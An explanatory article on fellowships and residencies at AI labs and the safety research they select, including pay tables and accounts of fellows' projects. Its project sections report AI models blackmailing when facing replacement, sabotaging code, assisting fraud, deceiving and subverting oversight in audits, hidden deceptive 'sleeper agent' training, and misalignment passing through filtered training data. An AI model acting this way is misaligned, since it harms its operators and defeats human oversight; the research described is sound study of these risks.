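# Fellowships and Residencies Run by AI Labs, and the Safety Research They Select

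## What are lab-run fellowships and residencies?

Lab-run fellowships and residencies are paid, fixed-term placements in which outsiders do research at an artificial intelligence (AI) company under the guidance of its staff. A "lab" in this field is a company that builds the most capable AI models. The three labs covered here are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Their placements last between six weeks and six months. Some are a way into the lab's general research teams, and others are mainly for AI safety work.

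OpenAI created its Residency as a new version of its earlier Fellows and Scholars programs. The safety fellowships are more recent. Anthropic launched its Fellows Program in December 2024 (Rumage, 2026, *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*). It planned the program as a pilot for 10 to 15 people because it knew of many capable engineers and researchers who were interested in safety but unsure how to move into it. Anthropic says more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025. OpenAI announced its own pilot safety fellowship in April 2026.

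### Safety research, empirical and conceptual

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. Anthropic's *Alignment* describes the alignment team's task as understanding the risks of AI models and finding ways to keep future ones "helpful, honest, and harmless". The field is wider than that team's work. Anthropic's fellows can work on scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check), interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an output), defenses against deliberate misuse, and model welfare (whether AI systems have interests that deserve moral weight). OpenAI (2026) included ethics and privacy among its fellowship's priority areas.

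Empirical safety research consists of running experiments on existing models and reporting the measurements. One example from the Anthropic program is a study of "subliminal learning". Fellows used a "teacher" model with a preference for owls to generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student also came to prefer owls, although the numbers had nothing to do with birds. Harmful traits passed on in the same way, even after the researchers rigorously filtered the data. The effect appeared only when both models had the same base model.

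Conceptual research relies mainly on argument, definition or proof, without experiments on models. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, is a well-known example. It considers a machine that can take an action whose value to its user, U, may be positive or negative. The machine has only a probability distribution over U. It can act at once, which has an expected value of E(U), the average over that distribution. It can also switch itself off, which has a value of 0, or wait and let the user decide. If the user knows U and permits the action only when U is positive, waiting has an expected value of E(max(U, 0)), which is never lower than E(U) or 0. A machine that is unsure what its user wants therefore has a reason to let the user switch it off. The advantage of waiting shrinks to nothing as the machine becomes certain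 of U, and waiting can become a disadvantage if the user often judges badly.

Some programs outside the labs have paid for conceptual work directly. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, ran a fellowship for academic philosophers in 2023 that led to more than 25 papers and a special journal issue.

Both kinds of research usually start from a threat model, an account of how AI could cause serious harm. In one threat model, criminals use language models to automate cyberattacks that now require skilled operators. In another, a model that faces replacement takes harmful steps to prevent it. Anthropic's fellows have studied both, because a team can test each with present-day models. Other threat models, such as a failure that would arise only in systems far more capable than today's, give researchers less to measure. If a lab asks for a paper within four months from people whose main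 skill is programming, they will tend to study harms that they can reproduce in an existing model in that time. The people who select projects and participants therefore have some influence over which threat models researchers gather evidence on, though the size of that influence is disputed.

### How the arrangements differ

By comparison, an ordinary research job at a lab has no planned end date. The researcher uses the lab's internal models, code and computing systems and works on whatever the team needs. Anthropic can usually help these employees get visas and expects them in an office at least a quarter of the time, but neither policy applies to its fellows.

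A residency comes closest to a job. OpenAI's *Residency 2026* (2025), the posting for the latest round, states that residents join the company's research teams as full-time employees, which places them within its own systems. OpenAI does not consider the Residency an internship, and a copy of its FAQ at Granted AI excludes anyone still enrolled in a degree. The company calls the program a "talent discovery engine" and makes full-time offers to residents who perform well on their teams.

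Anthropic's residency is somewhat different. Anthropic (2026) describes it as a paid, fixed-term research program in which residents work on problems that Anthropic researchers have outlined, with a mentor, a dedicated compute budget (money for processing time) and access to the most capable (frontier) models. Some years earlier, the company had advertised for a "Resident" with expertise in another technical discipline. It now aims for each resident to be able to continue in AI research full-time, at Anthropic or elsewhere. When it launched its fellowship, the goal was for each fellow to produce a research paper as first or joint first author.

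Student researchers remain enrolled at a university while they work at the lab. Google DeepMind's *Student Researcher Program* accepts bachelor's, master's and doctoral students, who work at least four days a week in a Google office alongside their host team. Google pays them a salary, and they would ordinarily use the company's own tools. In the program description reprinted by Opportunity Desk (2025), Google says it hires students for projects "aligned to company priorities". The required output is loosely defined, and *Student Researcher, PhD, Fall 2026* lists only one responsibility, which is to take part in research on large-scale, real-world problems. The program is not specific to safety, and Google considers each applicant for relevant positions across its AI teams.

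Fellows are the least integrated into the lab. When Anthropic launched its program, it wrote that fellows would "not be officially employed by Anthropic", and it has since told applicants that they will primarily use external infrastructure, such as open-source models. OpenAI uses stricter wording, saying that its safety fellows receive credits for its public programming interface but "will not have internal system access". Fellows are given more definite research goals than participants in the other arrangements. OpenAI expects a substantial output by the end, such as a paper, a benchmark (a standard test for models) or a dataset, and Anthropic aims for a public output, typically a paper.

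These restrictions can make a fellow's work easier to repeat, because other researchers can download the same models. They can also make it easier to publish, because a fellow who has seen no confidential material has less to clear. But a fellow without internal access can hardly study how the lab trains its newest models or how those models behave before release.

A program's name does not reliably indicate its terms. Anthropic's posting *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* describes a new fellowship, starting in January 2027, that gives participants access to the company's frontier models and internal evaluation tooling. An employer of record, a separate firm that acts as the legal employer, hires them on a fixed-term contract. The fellows are scholars from largely non-experimental disciplines, and Anthropic does not ask them for a paper. Their main duties include designing evaluations and training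 environments that test how well Claude reasons in philosophy, law, economics and similar fields.

### Programs open in 2026

Six programs took applications or participants during 2026. The start dates refer to the most recent round.

| Program | Start | Length | Pay | Intended participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows Program | January 2027 | 4 months | $3,850 a week | Engineers and researchers; no PhD or machine learning experience required |
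| Anthropic Residency | Flexible, after a November 2026 deadline | 6 weeks, 3 months or 6 months | Equivalent of $350,000–$500,000 a year | Professors in quantitative fields, technical founders, staff-level engineers |
| Anthropic Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship | January 12, 2027 | 4 months | $100,000–$167,000 in total | PhDs or equivalent in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy or law |
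| OpenAI Residency | 2026 | 6 months | $18,300 a month plus equity | Researchers from adjacent fields; no enrolled students |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | September 14, 2026 | Just under 5 months | Monthly stipend, amount not in the announcement | External researchers, engineers and practitioners |
| Google DeepMind student researcher roles | 2026 | 12 to 24 weeks | $98,000–$157,000 a year (US base) | Enrolled bachelor's, master's and doctoral students |

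The fellows' stipend is the figure Rumage reported in June 2026, and Anthropic adds about $15,000 a month for compute. Google's range combines a posting that offered doctoral students $118,000 to $157,000 a year with *Student Researcher, BS/MS, Fall 2026*, which offered other students $98,000 to $131,000. Those are company-wide US rates, and terms differ elsewhere. Google DeepMind also advertised six-month student placements in Paris and Grenoble that could lead to a jointly supervised PhD.

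The Anthropic fellows' stipend works out to about $200,000 a year, and the OpenAI residents' salary to about $220,000 before equity. Anthropic puts pay for its Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship at $300,000 to $500,000 a year, so a philosopher or legal scholar in that program earns at least 50% more than an Anthropic fellow who runs safety experiments. Part of the gap probably reflects seniority, since Anthropic asks the scholars, but not the other fellows, for a doctorate or equivalent research experience.

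The OpenAI and Anthropic residencies recruit people at different career stages. According to Fortune's *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (2025), OpenAI looks for aspiring researchers from fields such as physics and neuroscience, and does not aim the program at machine learning doctoral students or people working at rival labs. Anthropic wants people who have already led ambitious technical work. It argues that, as models improve, the scarce skill in AI research is increasingly the ability to frame an agenda and judge what is worth doing, which senior people in other quantitative fields often have. Jobmeerkat's *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026) describes the London role as a move into "empirical AI safety research" at £265,000 to £375,000 a year.

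Not all of Anthropic's fellows work on safety, either. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists five tracks, which Anthropic calls workstreams: AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy (under the name of the Anthropic Institute). Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good outputs. Like systems engineering, it is used to make models more capable as well as safer.

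### Independent programs and Constellation

Organizations that do not build frontier models run similar programs, and many people apply to both. The largest is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which operates in Berkeley and London. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) describes it as a 12-week full-time research sprint with a mentor from a major lab and an optional extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS pays participants $1,250 a week, about a third of the Anthropic stipend, but it also provides housing in Berkeley, a housing allowance in London, and $2,000 a week per person for compute. A separate MATS Residency pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year for 6 to 24 months and lets researchers pursue their own long-term agendas largely independently.

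Astra is a five-month fellowship in Berkeley for people who want to move into full-time safety work or found an organization. It pays $8,400 a month and requires no earlier experience in the field. MATS and Astra differ from the lab programs mainly in that no single lab owns them or sets their overall priorities, and participants may end up at any of several employers. At MATS, though, a participant whose mentor works at a lab may study much the same questions as a fellow in that lab's own program.

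Constellation, a Berkeley nonprofit, runs Astra and also helps with the labs' own fellowships. Isaac O (2026) describes Astra as Constellation's flagship in *Astra Fellowship 2027*. Constellation is the "official recruiting partner" of Anthropic's Fellows Program. According to Anthropic, it manages applications and interviews and runs the Berkeley workspace that fellows use. OpenAI's safety fellows can work at Constellation, beside fellows from other programs, or remotely, and OpenAI directs questions about applications to a Constellation email address. Anthropic takes applications for the Anthropic Residency and the Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship through its own job board instead.

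## What research do Anthropic's fellows do?

Anthropic's fellows mostly run experiments on language models (the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT) or build software that helps other researchers do so. When Anthropic opened applications in December 2024, it named five areas in which its staff would lead projects, and it still offers all five.

### The research areas

Scalable oversight came first on the list. Anthropic's example was an earlier study in which debate between models led to more truthful answers.

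The second area combined adversarial robustness with AI control. Robustness research protects a model against people who try to trick it, for example with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. Control research looks for precautions that would still work if the model itself worked against the people who run it.

Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw so they can study it, much as biologists study fruit flies or mice. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Anthropic trained models to behave maliciously in secret and found that later safety training did not fully remove the deception. A follow-up on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* drew on the fourth area, interpretability. Researchers used a probe, a simple tool that reads a model's internal activity, to detect when one of these models was about to behave dangerously.

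The fifth area was AI welfare, where Anthropic wanted a better understanding of the question as well as tests and remedies. One paper it cited tested whether language models make trade-offs when a task description assigns pain or pleasure to some of the options. Another was a proposal, without experiments, for judging an AI system's moral status from what it reports about itself.

Anthropic listed 18 earlier projects across the five areas, and about half came from collaborations between its own mentors and outside researchers. It had finished about a dozen such collaborations in the previous year, so the fellowship extended what its staff were already doing informally.

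For the cohort that starts in January 2027, Anthropic kept the original five safety areas and added AI security. It made larger additions outside safety research.

### Subliminal learning

In the subliminal learning study, which came out in July 2025, a "student" model picked up a "teacher" model's preference for owls from sequences of numbers. Anthropic credits the work to Alex Cloud, Minh Le and others, whose mentors included Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Owain Evans, who works outside the company.

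The trait did not pass to a student with a different base model. This helps rule out the most obvious explanation, that the numbers contained some hidden reference to owls, because a student of any kind should be able to pick that up. The signal seems to depend on how a particular model represents things internally. This would also explain why filtering fails, since a filter looks for content that a reader (human or machine) could recognize.

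The researchers found the same effect with data much closer to what AI companies use. They had a misaligned model (one with harmful tendencies) write out its reasoning on various problems, then trained another model on the reasoning that looked harmless. According to Anthropic's summary, this can make the second model misaligned too.

Because of the condition about base models, a model trained on text from a competitor's model would probably not inherit that model's hidden flaws in this way. The risk is greater when a company uses one version of its own model to generate training data for the next, which is a common way to build models.

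### Agentic misalignment

Another group of fellows studied how models behave as agents, which take actions for a user instead of only answering questions. According to Anthropic, the fellows tested 16 leading models in simulated companies, where each model could read sensitive information and send emails without asking for permission. The fellows then put the models under pressure. In some scenarios the model learned that the company was about to replace it, and in others its assigned goal conflicted with what the company was doing.

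The fellows tested whether models responded with harmful actions. Models from several companies did, and some resorted to blackmail. Rumage attributes the study to the program's first cohort.

Testing models from many developers was important because if only Claude had behaved this way, the most likely cause would have been something in Anthropic's own training. The behavior appeared in models from different companies, which suggests a more general cause. However, the developers use similar methods and much of the same public text, so the 16 results are not fully independent.

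The study is weaker evidence of how often such behavior occurs in practice. The fellows designed the scenarios as stress tests that gave the models both a motive for harm and the means to carry it out, and a real company might seldom put a model in that position. The models may also have treated the situation as fiction, which they would be less likely to do with a real inbox. The study shows that these models could act harmfully under pressure, but Anthropic and others would need data from actual use to estimate how likely that is.

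Anthropic continued this work in May 2026, when it used agentic misalignment to test how well safety training carries over to new situations. In July 2026 it published four more case studies with models from multiple developers, including some in which models sabotaged code and assisted fraud. Anthropic does not say which of these later posts fellows worked on.

### Circuit tracing

The fellows' interpretability project is a software library that shows some of the steps a model takes to reach an answer. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through many layers. Each position in a list, called a neuron, usually responds to several unrelated concepts, so reading neurons one by one explains little. The library, described in *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), uses more readable units, called features, and finds which of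 them led to a particular output.

Researchers obtain features by training a small auxiliary network. It takes a list of activations h and computes

z = f(Wh + b),

where W and b are learned values and f ensures that no entry of z is negative. It then uses z to predict a target list of activations, as Vz + c, where V and c are also learned. Training reduces the prediction error and also keeps most entries of z at zero. Each entry is a feature. Because z is often 32 times as long as h or longer, and only a few entries are active at a time, each one tends to correspond to a single concept. Researchers can then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. For instance, Hanna and colleagues looked at how Gemma-2, a small open model from Google, continues a sentence that starts "The keys on the cabinet". One of the features involved appears to become active at the end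 of a plural subject, which would help the model to choose a plural verb.

The circuit-tracing method uses an auxiliary network called a transcoder, which is trained to reproduce the output of one of the model's processing steps so that it can serve as a readable substitute for that step.

The remaining problem is to work out how features influence one another. The direct approach is to switch off each feature in turn and record how the output changes, but this requires a separate run of the model for every active feature. Faster approximations exist but are less accurate. Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic had found a way around this by holding certain parts of the model fixed at the values they take for a given prompt. The most important of these are the attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on the words before it. With those parts fixed, the input to each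 feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features and words, plus a constant. A researcher can then calculate all the contributions to one feature exactly in a single backward pass. Repeating this for every feature gives a network of causes and effects called an attribution graph.

The fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, made this existing method usable outside Anthropic at a time when no public implementation existed. Their version handles models with up to 14 billion parameters (learned values), while earlier open-source work had reached 2 billion. It saves memory by loading parts of the transcoders from disk only when needed. Users need only a single prompt, whereas earlier tools required them to construct a dataset first.

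A user might enter the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The library takes the model's ten most likely next words, or fewer if a smaller set covers 95% of the probability, and traces which features contributed to them. The user can then prune the graph, label its parts and test the explanation by changing the value of a feature. If the explanation is right, the model's answer should change accordingly.

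Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) names Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as the fellows' mentors. Anthropic released the tools on May 29, 2025, about ten weeks after the planned start of the first cohort. By then the team had used the tools to study multi-step reasoning and multilingual representations in Gemma-2 and in Llama 3.2, a small open model from Meta. A separate group, Decode Research, added them to Neuronpedia, a website where people can trace circuits without writing code.

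The graphs are incomplete in two known ways. The method fixes the attention patterns, so it often cannot explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. Transcoders also make errors, which appear in the graph as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. Hanna and colleagues warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of the influence passes through error nodes. The fellows tested the library on models far smaller than the ones Anthropic sells, so it is an open question how well the explanations carry over to larger models.

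### Petri

Fellows also produced Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic now uses on its own products. Petri automates alignment audits, which test AI models for behavior such as deception, flattery or cooperation with harmful requests. A person writes a short "seed" instruction that describes a situation to explore. An auditor model simulates that situation for the model under test over several turns of conversation, and a judge model then scores the transcript for misaligned behavior.

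Anthropic announced the first version of Petri in October 2025. Researchers ran 111 seed instructions on 14 leading models and elicited autonomous deception, attempts to subvert oversight, whistleblowing and cooperation with human misuse. Anthropic has included Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onward.

An audit of this kind depends heavily on the models that carry it out. The judge can misread a transcript, and the auditor explores only the situations that its instructions suggest. The tested model may also recognize that a scenario is artificial and behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and new measures to make the tests more realistic, and reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute had used the tool in its research. Two months later, Anthropic published a way to measure how easily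 someone can tell Petri's coding transcripts from real ones, which researchers can use to check whether the realism measures work.

### Counting projects by area and method

Anthropic refers applicants to its *Alignment Science Blog* for a full list of fellows' projects. But the blog's index doesn't distinguish fellows' work from staff work, and it leaves out the circuit-tracing tools and the original study of agentic misalignment.

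The table therefore gives two counts. The first covers all 40 posts from June 2025 to July 2026, except for one recruitment notice. The first cohort had been at work for about three months when this period began. Each post counts once, under the area that best fits Anthropic's one-line summary, and a new version of a tool counts as a separate post. The second covers the nine projects that Anthropic attributes to fellows on its current program page.

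| Main area | Blog posts, June 2025 to July 2026 | Projects attributed to fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Model organisms, audits and tests of behavior | 20 | 3 |
| Robustness, control and security | 9 | 3 |
| Training methods for alignment | 5 | 1 |
| Scalable oversight | 3 | 0 |
| Interpretability | 1 | 1 |
| AI welfare | 0 | 0 |
| General assessments and perspectives | 2 | 0 |
| Area not described | 0 | 1 |
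| Total | 40 | 9 |

The first row combines model organisms with audits because the two overlap. AuditBench, for example, includes 56 models with hidden behaviors, built to compare techniques for finding them. Interpretability is probably undercounted, since Anthropic's interpretability team publishes on a separate site. More notably, neither list includes a project on AI welfare, though Anthropic has offered the area to fellows since the program began.

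Some of the nine attributed projects are uncertain cases. Anthropic names one, TASTE, without describing it. Anthropic also credits a fellow with a method for blocking whole classes of jailbreaks using only a few examples, which became part of the safeguards for its more capable models. But the blog's index lists a paper on such a method in November 2024, a month before Anthropic announced the program. The fellow may have done the original research as an outside collaborator or developed the method further later.

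Of the 40 posts, 22 involve training models or altering them in some other way, and 16 involve testing models as they are or present tools for doing so. The other two report no new experiments. *The Persona Selection Model* discusses the idea that Claude is something like a character in a story that an AI writes, and the other post assesses the risk that Anthropic's deployed models could commit sabotage. Anthropic does not list either among its fellows' projects. All eight of the projects it describes consist of experiments or software for running them.

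Another reader might sort several posts into different areas, but almost all of the work would still involve experiments, because Anthropic asks its fellows to work on empirical questions. The count therefore reflects what the program set out to produce, and doesn't show what the fellows would have studied if they had been free to choose. Anthropic also decides which projects to advertise, and a striking experimental result is easier to advertise than an argument.

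Some posts could equally count as research into making models more capable. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, from June 2025, presents a way to bring out a model's skills without human-provided answers. The method could help people supervise a model on questions they cannot answer themselves, but it could also make the model better at its tasks, which is what a team with no interest in safety would use it for. From the start of the program, people could disagree about whether a project was safety or capabilities research. Since 2026, Anthropic has also offered fellowships that include work on capabilities.

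### From safety research to "AI research and engineering talent"

At launch, Anthropic said the program was meant to "accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent". It looked for people who wanted to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI and were excited to do empirical safety research full-time, including after the fellowship ended.

The first change was a separate security track, with applications due on January 12, 2026. Its stated purpose was to accelerate "AI security and safety research". Anthropic argued that AI had reached a turning point in cybersecurity, since Claude could now beat human teams in some competitions, and it wanted researchers to speed up the defensive use of AI. The safety posting for the same deadline kept its original purpose, and in March 2026 Anthropic was still describing the safety program in the same words it had used at launch.

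Anthropic changed the description by the next deadline, April 26, 2026, writing that the program was "designed to foster AI research and engineering talent". It said it was expanding the program across its teams because the safety fellowship had been a success, with safety as one of five workstreams.

Anthropic also changed its criteria for applicants. It previously asked all fellows to be motivated by reducing catastrophic risks and to want to move into safety research. It now asks them to care about making AI "safe and beneficial for society as a whole" and to want to move into AI research. Anthropic still mentions catastrophic risk only for the safety workstream, where wanting to reduce it might make an applicant a particularly good fit.

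The security workstream remains close to the original program. In its best-known project, the fellows Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian, mentored by Nicholas Carlini and Alwin Peng, developed AI agents that found vulnerabilities worth $4.6 million in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. The agents also found two previously unknown ("zero-day") flaws. Anthropic presents this as a demonstration that AI can now exploit software profitably on its own. The finding warns defenders, but attackers can use tools that find weaknesses too.

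The machine learning systems workstream is mostly engineering. Anthropic's sample projects include a simulator of specialized AI chips that runs on an ordinary processor, and software that lets an existing open-source project run on more types of these chips. Fellows might also build computing infrastructure for other fellows' projects. Anthropic suggests that people with experience in high-performance computing, for example in financial trading, would be a good fit. The workstream's projects can support safety research, particularly when other fellows use the infrastructure, but the posting has no requirement that they relate to safety.

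The reinforcement learning workstream more openly mixes capabilities and safety research. One sample project is to create training environments that improve Claude's capabilities in the fellow's own field of expertise, and another is to build environments for safety-related tasks. Others concern the quality of training data, reinforcement learning algorithms, and how models generalize from training. Anthropic describes part of the program as "capabilities-focused projects" and directly supports the fellows who work on them, while Constellation supports the safety and security fellows. Anthropic plans to separate the applications for the two groups in future rounds.

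It is hard to tell how far this has shifted the program's balance. The safety workstream has kept its five areas almost word for word, and its list of potential mentors was nearly the same in April 2026 as in January, except that Carlini and Jan Leike were no longer on it. Anthropic named 13 potential mentors for safety that spring, compared with two for machine learning systems, and seven for reinforcement learning in a later posting. If each mentor takes a similar number of fellows, safety is still the largest of these workstreams. But the lists are only examples of possible mentors, and Anthropic doesn't break down its 200-plus fellows by workstream. Some of them may have done no safety research, so the total alone is a poor measure of how many people the program has brought into the field.

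## Who decides what a fellow works on?

Anthropic's researchers pitch project ideas to fellows, and each fellow chooses one and develops it in close collaboration with a mentor. Every safety project has to address an empirical question and fit the company's research priorities. Anthropic refers applicants to its public list of recommended research directions for a rough idea of those priorities.

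### From pitch to project

Anthropic has published little about what happens between the pitch and the start of work. MATS, where a group of Anthropic researchers also mentors participants, has published more. Nine of the eleven mentors in that group were on Anthropic's March 2026 list of potential mentors for its own program, so the two procedures are probably very similar.

According to MATS's *Anthropic*, the company runs a "Project Pitch Session" when the program starts. Participants then have about a week to try out projects and "derisk" them, which means checking early for problems that would make the work fail later. They submit their preferences and, in the second week, receive their assignments. Whoever pitched the idea becomes the primary mentor, and other supervisors can join as co-mentors. MATS participants may also pitch their own ideas. Anthropic doesn't mention this option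 for its fellows, though a mentor could presumably take up a fellow's suggestion.

The trial week probably favors experiments, because someone with an experimental idea can write a small test in a few days and see whether the expected effect appears. Ethan Perez, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team and is on both lists of mentors, has recommended working this way. In *How I select alignment research projects*, a 2024 interview, he described finding projects through quick experiments and often judging their importance along the way. This approach works well if existing lines of research are sound and mainly need more people. It is less likely to reveal that a whole line of research is mistaken, and someone whose idea takes a month of reading to evaluate will have little to show after a week.

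Mentors' interests also limit the choice. Samuel Marks leads a team that wants to detect when a language model is lying, even when its text doesn't give it away, so he is an obvious mentor for a fellow who shares that interest. An area on offer may still lead to no projects if mentors pitch few ideas in it or fellows prefer others. This may be why the projects Anthropic advertises don't include AI welfare, even though two of the mentors list it as an interest.

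### How much freedom fellows have

The available first-hand accounts come from people who worked with Perez through MATS and Astra, before Anthropic had its own fellowship. In *Tips for empirical alignment research* (2024), Perez writes that he defines the project himself for some junior collaborators, such as first-time researchers, and generally guides people toward work that matches their skills. One of his Astra fellows commented under it that Perez's collaborators book too few meetings with him and underestimate how much it helps to keep him informed. Perez's fellows evidently had plenty of day-to-day independence, perhaps too much, while he had a large say in the direction of the work.

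Anthropic planned a similar division of labor for its program. At launch, the company looked for people who could do research independently "while incorporating feedback on direction", and promised weekly research meetings and discussions over Slack.

Anthropic gives even its senior residents problems that its own researchers have outlined, although it recruits them partly for their ability to frame a research agenda. It also offers its conceptual reasoning fellows "a concrete, scoped project". These fellows may have long careers behind them, but many are new to AI research. Even so, the pattern suggests that Anthropic wants help with its own questions as well as a way to train newcomers.

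### The budget

Anthropic gives each fellow a living stipend and money for research. The table compares the first cohort's terms with those in spring 2026.

| | First cohort, 2025 | Spring 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 6 months (about 26 weeks) | 4 months (about 17 weeks) |
| Weekly stipend | $2,100 | $3,850 |
| Total stipend | About $55,000 | About $65,000 |
| Monthly research money | About $10,000 | About $15,000 |
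| Total research money | About $60,000 | About $60,000 |
| Total per fellow | About $115,000 | About $125,000 |

The stipend has since gone up in at least one workstream. For economics and policy fellows who start in January 2027, Anthropic offers $4,615 a week, or about $78,000 over 17 weeks.

Research money per fellow has stayed at about $60,000, but fellows now have four months to spend it instead of six. The shorter period suits projects that are ready for large experiments early. The first cohort's money also had to cover "human data" (paying people to write or judge examples) and other expenses, so the two amounts aren't quite equivalent. Those fellows shared a budget, so one could spend more than $10,000 in a month if others spent less.

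*MATS 9 retrospective and advice*, a participant's account, gives an idea of what such sums buy. MATS budgeted $1,000 a week for each fellow at the time, and the participant and a teammate asked for another $3,000. A few fellows who ran reinforcement learning experiments spent more than $40,000 in three months. Anthropic's current allowance comes to $45,000 over three months, enough for a project of about that size. The first cohort's allowance would have come to $30,000 over the same period. Neither amount is nearly enough to train a leading model from scratch, so fellows have to start from existing models.

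### What the conditions favor

If matching at Anthropic takes as long as it does at MATS, it uses up the first week of a fellow's four months, and writing a paper can easily take the last three or four weeks. That leaves about three months for the research itself, though Anthropic says extensions are possible. A project fits best when the software already exists and the mentor knows what the first experiment should be. A study of how people's reliance on a chatbot changes over a year would take too long.

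Expecting fellows to produce a public output, such as a paper, favors questions that will yield a publishable result whatever the answer. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. It now gives that figure for only one earlier cohort, and says that over 65% of all fellows have published work from their fellowship. Some of the others may be recent fellows who are still finishing, while some may have had projects that failed or results that nobody wanted to publish.

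Anthropic's public terms for the program don't include any rules on publication. Neither the launch announcement nor the March 2026 posting mentions pre-publication review, a right to delay or block papers, or who owns the results. A fellow's contract may cover these points. Anthropic has allowed the publication of some unflattering results, such as those of the agentic misalignment study, but outsiders can't tell whether it has ever held a paper back.

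The restriction to public models has loosened slightly. At launch, Anthropic said "all" projects would use open-source models and public interfaces, and it now says fellows will "primarily" use such outside resources. A public interface lets a fellow send prompts to a commercial model and read its replies, which is enough to test the model's behavior. To examine a model's internal activity or retrain it freely, a fellow needs a model that anyone can download. Interpretability projects therefore tend to use open models, as the circuit-tracing library does. Fellows still mostly cannot study Claude's own training.

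### Two imagined projects

Suppose one fellow, an experimenter, chooses a project comparing two methods of detecting a model's lies. One uses a probe that reads the model's internal activity, and the other uses a series of follow-up questions. In the trial week, she trains a small open model to lie about a single topic and checks whether a probe can separate its lies from its true answers. By the end of the week, she and her mentor have a measure of how well the probe does this.

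Her costs are modest. Putting 2,000 questions to four models, with four follow-up questions each time, takes 40,000 replies. At an assumed ten cents each, these cost $4,000, so she could run the whole test three times for less than one month's allowance. She could still publish if the probe failed, because other researchers would want to know when they can't rely on it. Her biggest difficulty is that a model trained to lie on command may not resemble one that learned to lie by accident. She can state that limitation in the paper and leave the problem for later work.

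Another fellow, a theorist, wants to extend the off-switch game, in which a machine that is unsure what its user wants can do best by letting the user decide whether it may act. Suppose the user judges correctly with probability p, whatever the stakes. Let G be the expected gain, E(max(U, 0)), and L the expected loss, E(max(−U, 0)). Acting at once is worth G − L. Waiting for the user's decision is worth

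pG − (1 − p)L,

because a good action goes ahead only when the user recognizes it, and a bad one goes ahead whenever the user makes a mistake. Waiting is better than acting only if pL is greater than (1 − p)G. If the action is equally likely to gain 3 or lose 1, then G is 1.5 and L is 0.5, and the user has to be right more than 75% of the time.

The theorist could finish that calculation in an afternoon. It is harder to work out what happens when the machine can change p through what it tells the user. The machine could withhold bad news to get permission, but an honest explanation of its plans would also change the user's mind. A useful theorem would need a definition that separates informing someone from manipulating them, and he can't know in advance whether finding one will take three weeks or three years.

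His trouble starts in the trial week, when he has nothing comparable to the experimenter's pilot result. A mentor can't judge from the easy calculation whether the hard part is possible. If his first definition fails in the third month, he may have nothing to publish, whereas the experimenter could still report a failed probe as a finding. He could spend some of his research money on having models search for proofs and counterexamples, but most of it would go unspent. The restriction to public models wouldn't affect him.

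*How (not) to choose a research project* is an account by three MATS participants of their trouble choosing a project while working with John Wentworth, an AI alignment theorist. They spent their first week on project selection and decided to look for a general method of turning intuitive concepts, such as roundness, into exact mathematical ones. They hoped it would later work for concepts such as agency. After some reading and a conversation with another researcher, they concluded that the project was bad and went back to choosing. This all happened within three weeks, almost a fifth of the length of an Anthropic fellowship.

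A theorist with a narrow question and a good mentor might well finish a paper in four months. *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* describes a small program in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to pursue goals. The fellowship lasted three months and went well enough that the organizer extended it by four more. At Anthropic, time is less of an obstacle to theory than the rule that projects must be empirical and the need for a mentor who wants to supervise a proof.

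### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic explains its general approach to research in the company description attached to its job postings. It views AI research as "an empirical science" with as much in common with physics and biology as with traditional computer science. It says that the most important research will be "big science", and that it concentrates on a few large efforts rather than "smaller and more specific puzzles".

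Physics has theorists as well as experimenters, so the comparison with physics doesn't settle the matter. The emphasis on experiments makes more sense as a view about AI today. Nobody designed a language model's behavior line by line, so researchers often can't work out from first principles what it will do and have to test it. That is a good reason to run many experiments, though not to abandon other methods. The argument is weaker for future systems, which nobody can test yet.

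The preference for big science is hard to satisfy in a fellowship, because one person working for four months is more likely to solve a specific puzzle than to complete a large research effort. Mentors who pitch projects can get around this by dividing a large problem into pieces that a fellow can finish, then connecting the results. In the MATS stream, the mentors also collaborate with one another and share infrastructure.

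The case for letting mentors set the projects is strongest for beginners, who don't know which ideas other researchers have already tried or which problems are harder than they look. A mentor can save them months of false starts, and will probably give more attention to the mentor's own idea. Anthropic had seen the benefit in its earlier collaborations, which it said had sped up progress toward its own safety priorities, whatever the newcomers' previous experience. The three theorists at MATS chose freely and got it wrong, although they may have learned a good deal from doing so.

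However, fellows who work on pitched projects get less practice at deciding which questions are worth asking, a skill Anthropic now considers increasingly important in AI research. Many fellows also hope for a job at the company, which may make them slow to tell a mentor that a pitched project is unimportant or has little to do with safety. A co-mentor from outside Anthropic, like the one on the subliminal learning study, could make such objections easier, but the program doesn't guarantee one.

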